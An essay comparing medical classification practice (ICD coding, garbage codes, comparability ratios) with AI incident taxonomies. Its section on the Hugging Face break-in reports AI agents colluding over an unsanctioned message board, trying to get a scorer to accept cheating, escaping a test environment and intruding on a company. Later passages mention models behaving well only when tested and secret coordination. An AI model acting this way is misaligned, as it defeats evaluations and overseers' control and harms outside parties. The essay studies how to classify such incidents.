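The coders chose the main code almost as well in the complicated cases as in the simple ones. Most of the extra errors were in the additional codes, and about two-thirds of the errors in combining codes were omissions. This is fairly reassuring because a record with only the right main code is no worse than one in a single-category system. But counts of the additional codes would be unreliable. If a third of coders forget to record where a fall happened, a third of the falls at home will be missing from the count. If the coders improve the following year, the count will rise even if no more people fall at home.

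One exam case especially relevant to AI incidents described a patient who had lost hearing after a normal dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic. The coders had to record the harm, the cause and the "mode", meaning how the cause led to the harm. Only 51.7 percent got everything right. Of the 47 who coded the harm correctly, 17 omitted or miscoded the cause or the mode. This was a single case, and the exam came after very little training, so experienced coders might do much better. But the pilot used leading hospitals with good computer systems, and real medical records are messier than exam questions.

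Pilots elsewhere had similar results. According to the review *ICD-11 and diabetes* (2026), a 2025 pilot in Chile found 33 errors in the main diagnoses of 457 hospital discharges, and 97 percent of these errors were failures to add a necessary code. A pilot in West China found that some cases needed up to eight codes.

Combining codes can also give coders two ways to record the same condition. ICD-11 has a specific code for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Mabon and colleagues found that coders could instead combine the code for unspecified retinopathy with the one for type 2 diabetes. A researcher who searched only for the specific code would miss patients recorded with the combination. WHO's software has rules to catch such duplicates, but in 2022 they did not catch this one.

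When a case has several codes, the people who analyse the data have to read them together. *New ICD-11 features for coding late sequelae and chronic post-procedural conditions* gives the example of a patient with a tightened scar from an old burn. The record includes a code for the burn and another showing that the problem is a late effect. A researcher who counts every burn code will mistakenly include this patient among the year's new burns.

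### Coding the Hugging Face break-in

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a good test for AI taxonomies because it fits many categories. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on an investigation of the agents' behaviour for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board from 7 to 13 July. They spent much of their effort trying to get the evaluation's scorer to accept cheating.

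In outline, a coder could record the event on four axes:

- Cause: AI agents pursued a high score in a way that their developer did not intend.
- Harm: a company suffered an intrusion into its computer systems.
- Timing: the event happened during testing.
- Responsible party: OpenAI, which built the agents and ran the test.

A coder who had to choose one category would leave out most of this information. The table gives the most likely choice under each scheme, though other coders could reasonably disagree.

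| Scheme | Likely category | What someone who saw only the category would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's areas of risk | Misalignment | The isolation around the test also failed, which better engineering might have prevented |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Malfunction | The event was a cyberattack, which the report discusses under malicious use |
| CSET's harm framework | Tangible harm to a company | No human ordered the attack |
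| MIT Causal Taxonomy (timing only) | Before deployment | The harm reached a company outside the test |
| MIT Domain Taxonomy | AI pursuing its own goals | Many agents worked together |
| Sorting by responsible party | Developer | The agents acted against the developer's wishes |

Some of these omissions could mislead decision-makers. A government that counted AI cyberattacks by looking under "malicious use" would miss one of the best-known attacks of the year. An insurer might treat "before deployment" as a sign that only the developer was at risk. The EU's code of practice partly avoids the problem because companies have to assess both cyberattacks and loss of control, so they never have to decide which of the two a case is.

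Borrowing the form of the death certificate might help. The intrusion would go on line (a), the agents' escape from the test environment on line (b) and their attempt to cheat on line (c). Whatever inclined them to cheat, perhaps something in their training, would go on line (d). Failed isolation and the message board could go in Part II. If line (d) stayed blank, the General Principle would select the attempt to cheat, and the case would count as misalignment.

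But another coder might use line (d) for OpenAI's decision to run the test with those safeguards, and a third might trace the chain back to competition between AI companies. Moriyama and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a passage from *Huckleberry Finn*, in which a character complains that if a man stubs his toe, takes poison, falls down a well and breaks his neck, only a fool would say that he died of a stubbed toe. Medical coders have WHO rules for handling a doubtful chain, but none of the AI schemes in the table has comparable rules.

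The cause may also take a long time to establish. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks outside researchers would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. For the most thorough investigations, they would also need to remove parts of the training data and see how the behaviour changed. Wijk and colleagues had six days in all at OpenAI. With separate codes, a database's editors can publish the harm and the timing at once and mark the cause as provisional. If they had to use a single category based on cause, they would have to wait, or guess and later move the case from one total to another.

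### Several taxonomies for the same incidents

The AI Incident Database already lets people apply different taxonomies to the same incidents. Its *List of taxonomies* includes three. CSET's taxonomy covers harms; the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy covers technical causes; and the MIT repository's taxonomy covers risk domain, responsible entity, intent and timing. The organisations that contribute the taxonomies remain responsible for them, so the people who run the database don't have to decide which is best.

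This arrangement can preserve totals that add up, provided that each axis allows only one answer per incident. Imagine a database with 100 incidents:

| | Financial loss | Physical injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Malfunction | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The causes and the harms each add up to 100. Someone who saw only the causes would think misuse and malfunction equally important, but with both axes a regulator responsible for physical safety can see that malfunctions caused 35 of the 40 injuries. The objection about double counting applies when coders can give several answers on one axis, as they do with the technical failures in Goals, Methods and Failures.

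Several taxonomies are harder to keep up to date than one. The database's list describes the MIT taxonomy as having 23 specific domains, but the repository now has 24, including a new one for risks from several AI systems interacting. Someone who coded the Hugging Face attack with the older version would have no domain for the agents' cooperation.

The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (May 2025) sets conditions for accepting more taxonomies. A new taxonomy should fit the incidents in the database without largely duplicating an existing one. Its definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes, and it should have neither too many categories nor too few. The policy favours taxonomies whose makers have already applied them to the relevant incidents and will keep doing so. This matters because two taxonomies can be compared only on incidents that have codes in both. A new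 taxonomy should also have a machine-readable format, a unique identifier for each category and, ideally, a way to match its categories to those of other major taxonomies.

Two of the policy's choices are more debatable. Categories should describe incidents "without blaming implicated parties", which makes sense for a public database that relies on news reports but could exclude a scheme like Critch and Russell's, which includes the category "wilful indifference". The policy also requires clear definitions but includes no requirement to measure how well coders agree. A taxonomy could meet all seven of the policy's principles and still produce codes that depend on who did the coding.

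Even a full set of codes may not show which cause led to which harm. Suppose a hospital's records system leaks a patient's file and also recommends the wrong drug. A coder lists two causes, a hacker and poor training data, and two harms, loss of privacy and injury, but the list doesn't link each harm to its cause. ICD-11 coders deal with this by repeating the code for a fall after each injury it caused, and the Chinese hospitals found that this took substantial effort.

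An ontology solves the problem by recording the links as well as the categories. Golpayegani and colleagues developed the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) to help companies document risks under the EU's AI Act. It links a risk source to a risk, the risk to a consequence, and the consequence to an impact. The consequence is the direct outcome, while the impact is the effect on people, society or the environment. For the dosing program, the source is the gap in the training data, the risk is that the program recommends the wrong dose, the consequence is that a child receives it, and the impact is the child's illness.

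AIRO also lets people attach a safeguard to any of these steps. Better data would address the source, a warning on the nurse's screen would address the risk, and an antidote would address the consequence. A hospital manager could then see that all the existing safeguards depended on the nurse, which a plain list might not show.

Golpayegani and colleagues keep the basic structure separate from a longer vocabulary, which has 44 types of risk source but only 5 types of impact. They found that new standards and drafts of the law mostly added specific terms rather than changing the main concepts. A database could therefore add a new kind of attack to the vocabulary without changing the links in its older records.

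AIRO's designers tested it by describing an imaginary system for monitoring exams and two real systems, Uber's facial recognition checks on its drivers and a Spanish police system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. These examples show that AIRO can represent quite different cases, but the designers did the coding themselves. Since nearly half of the Chinese coders failed to record one drug's harm, cause and mode correctly, anyone who wants to adopt AIRO for a database should first ask several outsiders to code the same incidents and compare their answers.

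## How finely to divide the categories

Anyone who asks several people to code the same incidents also has to decide how many categories to give them. Splitters prefer many narrow categories, arguing that broad ones hide differences that affect what to do. Lumpers prefer a few broad categories because they think narrow ones contain too few cases to learn from.

### Two fevers and the case for splitting

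In the early nineteenth century, most British and American doctors regarded typhus and typhoid as forms of one fever. Both can cause weeks of high temperature, a rash and delirium. In 1837 William Gerhard, a physician in Philadelphia, reported that typhoid left ulcers in the small intestine and typhus did not. Around 1850 William Jenner looked at where patients at the London Fever Hospital had fallen ill. When several came from the same house, they usually had the same fever. If typhus and typhoid had been one disease that varied from person to person, he should have found both in the same house more often.

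The two fevers also spread differently. People catch typhoid from water and food contaminated with sewage, while body lice carry typhus. A city can reduce typhoid with sewers and clean water, but to reduce typhus it has to relieve overcrowding and get rid of the lice in people's clothes. England's General Register Office began counting the two separately in 1869.

Suppose a town has 200 deaths from "fever" in a year, builds a waterworks, and has 190 the next year. An official who sees only those totals may conclude that clean water does little. With separate counts, she might see that typhoid deaths fell from 80 to 30, while deaths from other fevers rose from 120 to 160 because of a typhus outbreak.

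Victor McKusick, a geneticist at Johns Hopkins University, described the general problem in *On Lumpers and Splitters, or the Nosology of Genetic Disease* (1969). One gene can have effects all over the body, which doctors should lump together as one disease. For example, eye specialists had described streaks at the back of the eye and dermatologists had described a skin disease, without realising that both belonged to one condition. But different genes can also produce the same appearance, in which case doctors should split the category. McKusick printed a photograph of a meeting of people with dwarfism, in which he said an experienced observer could pick out more than a dozen separate conditions. Studying the genetics of "short stature" without separating them would teach researchers very little.

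McKusick thought that differences in appearance were the most treacherous basis for splitting, and he preferred tests of the underlying cause. If two deaf parents have the same recessive form of deafness, all their children should be deaf. He described a deaf Amish person and a deaf Mennonite whose three children could all hear, which suggested that the parents' deafness came from different genes. Similarly, blood from a patient with haemophilia A corrects the clotting defect in blood from a patient with haemophilia B, so they can't be missing the same clotting factor.

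AI developers can run tests of this kind too, like the ones that could explain the county assistant's false answer about the bridge.

There is also direct evidence that broad AI categories hide differences. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 language models on 5,694 risky requests and recorded how often each model refused. The models refused hate speech more consistently than anything else. They mostly refused to write it about people's age, but many wrote it about gender, occupation or genetic information. Under self-harm, they refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide or eating disorders. These models are now out of date, but a developer who had seen only the overall figure for hate speech might have thought there was little left to fix.

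### Too few cases to count

The same benchmark illustrates the lumpers' objection. Each of its 314 narrow categories contains about 18 requests. If a model refuses half the requests in a category, the margin of error is about 23 percentage points either way, and probably more because many of the requests are rewordings of one another. A gap between one model's refusal rates for cutting and suicide could therefore be luck, although a gap that appears in many models is harder to dismiss. With 45 broader categories of about 127 requests each, the margin falls to about 9 points.

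William Farr complained that most existing classifications of disease would give him numbers this small. One system he studied, by the French physician François Boissier de Sauvages, had 10 classes, about 300 orders, and further divisions below those.

American hospitals later had a similar problem. Moriyama and colleagues describe the *Standard Nomenclature of Diseases and Operations*, which the American Medical Association last revised in 1961. It was so specific that researchers found it inefficient for retrieving hospital records for clinical studies, and this was the deciding argument for abandoning it.

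Geneticists still worry about spreading evidence too thinly. *The ClinGen Syndromic Disorders Gene Curation Expert Panel* describes how a panel of experts judges whether a gene causes a disease. The panel generally lumps conditions that share a molecular mechanism and whose symptoms form a spectrum. When too little is known about the mechanism, it considers diluted evidence a disadvantage of splitting. For example, ten affected families might be good evidence that a gene causes one disease, but weak evidence for each of two diseases if the families are divided between them.

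To see the effect on trends, suppose a regulator receives 120 incident reports a year, divided equally among the categories, and reports in one category double the following year.

| Number of categories | Incidents in the category, before and after | Chance of a change at least this large if the risk stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 and 60 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 12 and 24 | 6.5% |
| 24 | 5 and 10 | 30% |

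The last column shows how often a split at least as uneven as the one observed would occur by chance if the risk stayed the same. Each incident would then be equally likely to happen in either year, like heads or tails in a coin toss. With 10 categories, the regulator has 36 incidents over the two years, split 24 to 12. A split at least that uneven would occur 6.5 percent of the time, which narrowly misses the usual threshold of 5 percent.

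For a rough check, she can divide the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. Chance alone would rarely produce a result much above 2. The doubling is clear with 4 categories (3.2), borderline with 10 (2.0) and hard to distinguish from chance with 24 (1.3).

With 24 categories, she could wait and compare three years with the previous three. The counts would be 15 and 30, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 4 percent of the time. But by then the risk would have been twice as high for three years. She would also have more false alarms. If she investigates every change that passes the 5 percent threshold, she can expect up to about one a year with 24 categories, but at most one every five years with 4.

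Counts of real incidents vary more than the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, because one faulty update can cause dozens of incidents at once. Incidents are also scarce. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) counted 869 in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. Over all the years the database covers, that is an average of 36 for each of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains and fewer than 3 for each of AIR-Bench's 314 categories.

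Splitters can answer that the calculation assumes a whole category doubles, when the danger may be growing in only one part of it. Suppose each of the four broad categories contains six kinds of incident, with 5 cases of each a year, and one kind quadruples to 20. The total for its category rises from 30 to 45, which would happen by chance about 10 percent of the time. The increase in that one kind would happen by chance only 0.4 percent of the time. A regulator who tracks only the broad categories might well miss the increase.

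### Lists inside lists

A taxonomy can have both broad and narrow categories if the narrow ones fit inside the broad ones, as in Jacques Bertillon's lists of 44, 99 and 161 conditions. Bertillon gave a disease its own heading if it was common or could spread from person to person. In the two longer lists, he italicized the conditions that rarely or never caused death. The first revision, in 1900, dropped the middle list, though the United States kept it.

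The detailed list has since become much longer. Anderson and colleagues report that ICD-9 had nearly 5,000 categories for causes of death and ICD-10 about 8,000. Acute heart attack went from one code to six. A few conditions lost codes, such as the most common form of high blood pressure, which went from three to one. The extra codes need not make the counts too small, because a statistician can add together the counts for the six heart attack codes.

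Counts for narrow categories can be added up into totals for broad ones only if each narrow category belongs wholly to one broad category. In an AI database, a code for "cloned voices" would cover both scams and faked political speeches, which the MIT repository puts in different subdomains. Someone would then have to reread the cases to work out the subdomain totals.

The most detailed nested list for AI is AIR 2024, the taxonomy behind AIR-Bench. According to *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), the taxonomy's makers read 8 government policies and 16 company policies line by line and grouped the risks they found into four tiers. For example, unqualified legal advice is listed under advice in heavily regulated industries, which is part of operational misuses, which is part of system and operational risks. Zeng and colleagues used the tier with 45 categories to compare their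 benchmark with others because it balanced specific and general categories. They found that one earlier benchmark covered 32 of the 45 and another covered 12.

| Scheme | Categories at each level | Average per category with 120 incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | 3 | 40 |
| Google DeepMind's areas of risk | 4 | 30 |
| MIT Domain Taxonomy | 7, 24 | 17, 5 |
| Eticas | 10, 21, 70 | 12, 6, 2 |
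| AIR 2024 | 4, 16, 45, 314 | 30, 8, 3, 0.4 |

Companies' frameworks for dangerous capabilities have few categories. OpenAI's April 2025 version tracked three: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. So few categories are reasonable when each one requires expensive tests and can delay a launch. AIR 2024 leaves out these frameworks because it covers what companies forbid their users to do.

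Its lowest tier also depends on how companies happened to word their rules. Accounting and government services are separate categories because Google's policy for its Gemma models mentioned them, though no other developer's did. This detail is useful to a lawyer comparing policies, but someone counting incidents would seldom need it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues object that 314 types take too much effort to apply. A full audit by their company, Eticas, typically covers 10 to 30 subcategories.

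More categories also mean more boundaries for coders to disagree about. Rao and colleagues had a language model sort the risks in the MIT repository into its seven domains, and the model matched the human coders 83 percent of the time. The researchers did not count every mismatch as an error, because many risks fit more than one domain. One entry, for example, was about AI-generated content that could spread falsehoods, discriminate and leak private information. Sorting risks into the 24 subdomains would produce more cases like this.

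### Splitting only where the safeguard differs

GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, wanted a taxonomy for testing its chatbots. Its paper, *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), advises organisations to split a category only if the finer distinction supports a different way of reducing the risk. Otherwise, the extra category makes the taxonomy harder to maintain without helping anyone.

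Their own taxonomy has three main categories: undesirable content, specialised advice and political content. They divide hateful content by severity because the responses differ. A user might get a warning for discriminatory language but an immediate ban for outright hate speech. They also separate medical, legal and financial advice, mainly so that testers can choose the relevant tests. A chatbot that teaches biology, for instance, has to answer medical questions and should not fail a test for doing so.

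That second reason is closer to the rule that Galdon Clavell and colleagues follow. They split a category if assessing it would take two methods, and merge two categories that auditors would always test together. They divide bias into three groups because auditors need statistics to assess unequal outcomes, a close reading of the content to assess demeaning portrayals, and long-term monitoring to assess bias that builds up over time. The two rules can lead to different categories. If one test reveals both leaked addresses and leaked medical records, an auditor might put them in one category, but a hospital that stores only the medical records separately would want two.

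Goh and colleagues' rule would remove many of AIR 2024's narrowest categories. For example, it would merge unqualified advice on accounting with unqualified advice on law if the same training teaches a model to refuse both. The resulting taxonomy would also meet the first test of usefulness for decisions, since each remaining category calls for a different action.

The rule fails when dangers have no safeguards, because it separates them only by differences in their safeguards. For example, one model might behave well only when it detects a test, while a group of models might secretly cooperate against their instructions. If neither danger has a reliable safeguard, the rule would put both in one category of unsolved problems, although researchers would study them in quite different ways. Goh and colleagues avoid this difficulty by advising organisations to concentrate on present-day harms,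 since existential risk offers "limited practical guidance today". That advice is sensible for a government chatbot, but a research funder who followed it would neglect the dangers for which safeguards are most lacking.

Under the rule, Gerhard also should not have separated typhus from typhoid in 1837, when doctors could do little for either except nurse the patient. William Budd, a physician in Bristol, argued from the 1850s that sewage spread typhoid, and Charles Nicolle discovered the role of lice in typhus only in 1909. Doctors had to tell the fevers apart before they could trace how each one spread. If the two had been counted as one disease, typhus cases among people who never drank from a well would have misled an investigator who suspected it.

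A better rule would also allow a split where no safeguard exists but there is good evidence of different causes. Such a split should be provisional and stay within a broader category. If it turns out to be a mistake, the editors can add the two counts together, whereas splitting an old category means rereading every case in it. Doctors have made mistaken splits. McKusick notes that one doctor described a hereditary syndrome of glandular tumours in 1954 and two others described theirs in 1955, before specialists recognised that the two syndromes were the same.

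Even a category with two or three cases can be useful, though not for measuring trends. The paediatrician Josef Warkany pointed out to McKusick that American institutions for people with intellectual disabilities probably held many patients with unrecognised syndromes. A doctor who saw only one such patient didn't know what to make of the case, and similar patients might be in other institutions. AI companies could have the same problem if each sees only one case of the same strange failure. A shared label would help them find one another's cases.

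### Categories that say too little

However many categories a list has, some cases will fit none of them. Bertillon put these under residual headings such as "other diseases" of a given part of the body. The ICD separates "other specified" conditions, which the doctor described but which have no code of their own, from "unspecified" ones, which the doctor described too vaguely. A finer classification can put more cases under "unspecified" because coders need more information to use it. ICD-10's codes for a heart attack depend on which part of the heart it affected, so if a doctor writes only "heart attack", the coder can't choose a specific code.

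Even a precise death certificate can end up under a vague code. If a doctor lists stomach cancer and, on the line below, gallbladder cancer, coders using ICD-9 would assign the death to gallbladder cancer. Coders using ICD-10 assign it to "ill-defined sites within the digestive system", because the rules no longer use the order of the entries to decide which cancer came first.

Some cause-of-death codes sound specific but reveal little about what started the chain of events leading to death. Heart failure, for example, can result from blocked arteries, diabetes, lung disease or cirrhosis. Researchers call these garbage codes. Murray and Lopez introduced the term in 1996, and *Algorithms for enhancing public health utility of national causes-of-death data* acknowledges that some people find it pejorative. AI probably has similar categories. "Hallucination", for example, describes a false output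 without identifying its cause.

Garbage codes are common even in rich countries. *Unsuitable Underlying Causes of Death for Assessing the Quality of Cause-of-death Reporting* (Flagg and Anderson, 2021) found that more than a third of American deaths in 2018 had an unsuitable underlying cause recorded.

| Problem with the underlying cause | Example | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown or ill-defined | Cardiac arrest | 2.2% |
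| A later step in the chain | Heart failure, acute kidney failure | 12.7% |
| Not specific enough | Cancer, with no site in the body | 19.8% |
| Total | | 34.7% |

That is nearly a million deaths. Heart failure alone accounted for 2.9 percent of all deaths, or more than 80,000. Some of these entries leave out more than others. Almost nobody can use "cardiac arrest", but "cancer" is still useful to someone comparing cancer with heart disease.

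The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates deaths by cause for the whole world, therefore grades garbage codes by how much uncertainty they leave about the cause of death. *Public health utility of cause of death data* (Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) describes four classes. Sepsis is in the vaguest class because it can follow an infection, a chronic disease or an injury. "Unspecified stroke" is in the most specific class because it leaves only three possible types of stroke. The two vaguest classes made up 16.9 percent of registered deaths in the data from 1980 to 2019. In 2015 their share ranged from 3.7 percent to 67.3 percent across locations, so a comparison of the raw figures would mostly have reflected how doctors filled in their forms.

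### Sharing out the garbage

The study reassigns these deaths to plausible underlying causes, which it calls redistribution. It has done this for about 166 million deaths, using four methods:

- Multiple-cause analysis (32.2 percent of the deaths) uses certificates that list the whole chain, to find out which diseases tend to lead to a condition such as sepsis.
- Negative correlation (27.8 percent) relies on the idea that, as coding improves, a vague code shrinks and the specific causes it was hiding grow.
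- Proportional redistribution (39.6 percent) divides the deaths among plausible causes according to how many deaths each cause already has.
- A method for impairments covers the remaining 0.4 percent.

Suppose a country has 10,000 deaths from pneumonia and 5,000 from diabetes, and complete certificates suggest that sepsis was involved in 20 percent of the pneumonia deaths and 10 percent of the diabetes deaths. That would be 2,000 pneumonia deaths and 500 diabetes deaths involving sepsis, a ratio of four to one. Suppose also that another 1,000 certificates list only "sepsis". If pneumonia and diabetes were the only plausible causes, the researchers would assign 800 of these deaths to pneumonia and 200 to diabetes.

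The results depend on whether the vague certificates resemble the complete ones. Johnson and colleagues had multiple-cause data from only 11 countries and territories and used a statistical model to extend the patterns to everywhere else. The model takes account of differences such as access to health care, but South Africa was the only African country among the 11. The estimates for places with the worst certificates therefore rely most on data from places that may be quite different.

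Outsiders have also found redistribution hard to check. *Mortality from Alcoholic Cardiomyopathy* examines a gap between official and estimated deaths from a heart disease caused by alcohol. The paper could not determine how many of the estimated deaths came from each garbage code, because the study had not released results for each cause. *Estimating cause-specific mortality in Madagascar* reports that most of the computer code for the study's 2016 round was public, but the full list of causes that could receive deaths from each garbage code was not, so the paper had to use a simplified method.

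Researchers can also find out what some of the people actually died of. *Redistributing deaths by ill-defined and unspecified causes on cancer mortality in Brazil* describes a method that França and colleagues proposed in 2014. They investigated some of the deaths with ill-defined causes and used the results to decide how to reassign the rest among specific causes. This costs more, but it tests the assumption that deaths with ill-defined causes resemble those with well-defined ones.

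Editors of an AI database would have particular reason to investigate unexplained malfunctions. Suppose they trace 81 malfunctions to missing information and 9 to deception by the AI system, but can't explain another 30. Proportional redistribution would assign 3 of the 30 to deception. Deception is harder to detect than missing information, so it probably caused more than 3 of them, and the corrected figures would probably understate the most worrying cause while looking complete.

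### When "other" grows

If the "other" category rises from 12 to 30 of a database's 120 incidents in a year, the most important possible explanation is that a new kind of danger has appeared. In 1981 the unexplained requests for pentamidine were an early sign of AIDS, and a run of odd cases in "other" could be a similar warning.

Some explanations are less alarming. Reports may have become shorter, perhaps because a new law produced many hurried ones, or two categories may overlap so much that coders give up choosing between them. Companies may also have learned that classifying an incident as "other" carries no legal duties. Each explanation calls for a different response, such as adding a category, redesigning the form, or checking how companies classify their own incidents.

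The editors can start by reading the 30 cases. If 15 of them involve AI agents misleading other agents, the database probably needs a new category. They could also replace "other" with three codes, which would make the next rise easier to interpret: "too little information", "fits no category" and "fits several". The MIT repository's "other" answer combines all three, so a change in its share would be hard to interpret.

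A shrinking "other" category isn't necessarily good news either. An editor who wants tidier figures can tell coders to use "other" less, and they will have to guess which category fits. A new kind of incident would then be filed under a heading where nobody would think to look for it.

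## How to revise a taxonomy and keep its trends comparable

Adding a category for AI agents that mislead other agents would classify those 15 cases properly, but it would also make the trends misleading. In the year of the change, "other" would shrink and the new category would rise from 0 to 15, even if agents had been misleading one another for years.

Leaving a taxonomy unchanged doesn't work for long either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a taxonomy that sorts incidents by technology and dates from before the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Such a taxonomy would now put most incidents under "other". The paper lists as an open problem how to choose categories that stay meaningful without constant revisions that make one year's figures incomparable with the next.

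The ICD's users have never agreed on how often to revise it. According to Moriyama and colleagues, frequent revisions make trends hard for statisticians to follow, while long gaps, like the one between ICD-9 and ICD-10, cause problems for people who use the codes for medical payments. Moriyama and colleagues find it frustrating when nobody can adjust for a break in a trend, but think it worse when people mistake the break for a real change in health.

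### Coding the same deaths twice

Statisticians measure the break with bridge coding. They take one set of death certificates and classify it under both the old version and the new one. The deaths are the same, so any difference between the two counts must come from the change of version. For each cause of death, they then calculate a comparability ratio:

comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under the new version / deaths assigned to it under the old version

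Multiplying an old count by this ratio estimates what the count would have been under the new version. Statisticians in the United States and in England and Wales have made such comparisons for every revision since the fifth, which took effect around 1940.

The United States switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 starting with deaths in 1999. To measure the effect, Anderson and colleagues took deaths from 1996 that had been coded under ICD-9 and recoded them under ICD-10. Their preliminary study covered 1,852,671 certificates, or 80 percent of that year's deaths. Deaths attributed to septicaemia, a severe infection of the blood, rose from 17,791 under ICD-9 to 21,258 under ICD-10, a ratio of 1.19. Counts for some other causes changed much more.

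| Cause of death | Ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Syphilis | 0.64 | Deaths from syphilis that had lasted a year or more moved to a code for late effects |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.70 | Coders more often treat pneumonia as the result of another condition |
| Cancer | 1.01 | Gains from pneumonia slightly outweighed losses to other categories |
| Septicaemia | 1.19 | Coders choose it over pneumonia when a certificate lists both, and septic shock joined the category |
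| Kidney disease | 1.23 | End-stage kidney disease moved in from a residual category |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.55 | "Alzheimer's-type dementia" moved in from presenile dementia |

The pneumonia figure comes from ICD-10's wider use of the rule that lets coders replace pneumonia with a condition that obviously led to it. Suppose a man is bedridden after a stroke and dies of pneumonia, and his doctor writes "pneumonia" in Part I and "stroke" in Part II. ICD-9 coders would often have counted the death under pneumonia, but ICD-10 coders count it under stroke.

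Official figures showed 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998 and 63,686 in 1999, a fall of 30.7 percent. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the unrounded ratio of 0.6982 gives 64,144 deaths, so the real fall was 0.7 percent. Without this adjustment, a health minister might have credited a vaccination campaign with the larger fall.

Bridge coding is laborious even with software. The American programs rejected about a fifth of the certificates, more than 450,000, and staff had coded only 13,703 of these by hand when the preliminary study came out. The rejected certificates included many for rare causes, maternal deaths and complications of surgery. Anderson and colleagues gave no ratio for causes that the sample clearly represented badly.

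CDC's *Comparability ratio* gives final ratios that are mostly close to the preliminary ones. The ratio for influenza and pneumonia barely moved, and the ratio for Alzheimer's disease rose from 1.55 to 1.58. The ratio for motor vehicle deaths rose more, from 0.85 to 0.95. Under ICD-10, coders were not supposed to assume that a vehicle had a motor unless the death certificate made this clear, but American officials decided that a crash on a road was enough to assume it, which restored most of the missing deaths to the category.

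### What a single ratio hides

The ratio for cancer was almost exactly 1, even though many deaths had moved into or out of the category. Some deaths moved from pneumonia to cancer, because coders now chose the cancer that had led to the pneumonia. Others moved from cancer to HIV, because ICD-10 accepts that HIV can lead to any cancer, while ICD-9 accepted only a few. Still others moved out of cancer because ICD-10 coders no longer read the word "mass" as a sign of cancer.

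Suppose a revision moves 200 of a category's 1,000 cases out and 200 different cases in. The ratio is 1, and the trend in the total shows no break. But a researcher testing a treatment on cases from that category now has a different group of patients, a fifth of whom would not have been in it before. To see this, she needs a table showing how many cases went from each old category to each new one. Moriyama and colleagues describe such tables as an alternative to ratios.

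Comparability ratios can also go out of date. Under ICD-9, coders counted a death as Alzheimer's disease only if the diagnosis was definite, and put "Alzheimer's-type dementia" under presenile dementia. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths from presenile dementia rose from 11,877 to 15,672, while deaths from Alzheimer's disease rose only from 21,397 to 22,725. ICD-10 counted nearly all of both as Alzheimer's disease, so the ratio for 1998 was probably at least 1.69. Anderson and colleagues thought it might have reached 1.8 or 1.9 by 1999. Someone who used the 1996 ratio would have seen a jump in Alzheimer's deaths between 1998 and 1999 and mistaken part of it for a worsening of the disease.

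Applying one ratio to every group of people is also risky. Suppose the ratio for pneumonia is 0.70 overall but 0.95 among people under 50, who less often have another disease that could have led to it. If 1,000 deaths under 50 were attributed to pneumonia under the old version and just as many people die of it the next year, 950 deaths will be attributed to it under the new version. An analyst who multiplies the old figure by 0.70 will expect 700 and report a false 36 percent rise among people under 50. For this reason, CDC warns that its ratios may not suit figures broken down by age, race or sex.

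A ratio from one country may not work in another. In 1929, the US Bureau of the Census sent 1,032 certificates, each listing several conditions, to statistical offices around the world and asked them to choose the primary cause of death on each. Eighteen countries replied. On average they agreed on 57.5 percent of the cases, and agreement between individual pairs of countries ranged from 32 to about 90 percent. The cases were deliberately difficult, so agreement on ordinary certificates would have been higher. Still, if offices apply the same rules differently, a change in the rules will affect their figures differently too.

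*Cause-specific mortality time series analysis* reports that ratios vary between countries and that most European countries had not used bridge coding to measure the effects of ICD revisions. It presents a statistical method that detects and corrects sudden jumps in the figures. The method needs no double coding, but it may not separate the effect of a new version from that of a real event. If a country changes its codes in the same year as a severe influenza epidemic, the figures alone can't show how much of the jump came from each.

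Another way to reduce the break is to regroup the old codes. CDC recalculated the 1980 to 1998 figures for ischaemic heart disease, lung cancer, homicide and several other causes using the ICD-9 codes that best matched the ICD-10 categories. This works only when the old codes are detailed enough.

### Codes for new diseases

Revisers can also protect the most important trends in advance. *The Sixth Revision of the International Lists of Diseases* explains that the 1948 list had to keep certain important categories comparable with the previous list, even though the classification changed so much overall. The maintainers of an AI database could similarly promise to keep five or six headline totals, such as deaths and financial losses, while still being free to change the subcategories beneath them.

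Some new diseases need a code before the next revision. ICD-10 has a block of spare codes for this purpose, and in 2020 WHO assigned U07.1 to confirmed cases of COVID-19 and U07.2 to suspected ones. Countries could start counting cases at once, without renumbering anything else.

But WHO also changed the rule for choosing the underlying cause. Under an April 2020 instruction, if the doctor had listed COVID-19 in Part I of the certificate, coders counted nearly every natural death as a COVID-19 death, even if the chain of events began with something else. *COVID-19 as cause of death* (Harteloh, 2025) measured the effect using 51,288 Dutch certificates from 2020 to 2022 that mentioned the disease.

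| Rule for choosing the underlying cause | Share of certificates counted as COVID-19 deaths |
|---|---|
| WHO's special instruction | 94% |
| COVID-19 had to begin the chain in Part I | 76% |
| As above, but dementia, diabetes and some other diseases in Part II took precedence, as they do over pneumonia | 49% |

Under WHO's special instruction, 48,042 deaths were counted as COVID-19, 1.91 times the 25,173 counted under the strictest rule. Harteloh argues that WHO should have kept its ordinary rules, because the special instruction moved deaths out of the counts for dementia and chronic lung disease and disturbed their trends. He would have tracked the epidemic through the compulsory reporting of infections instead.

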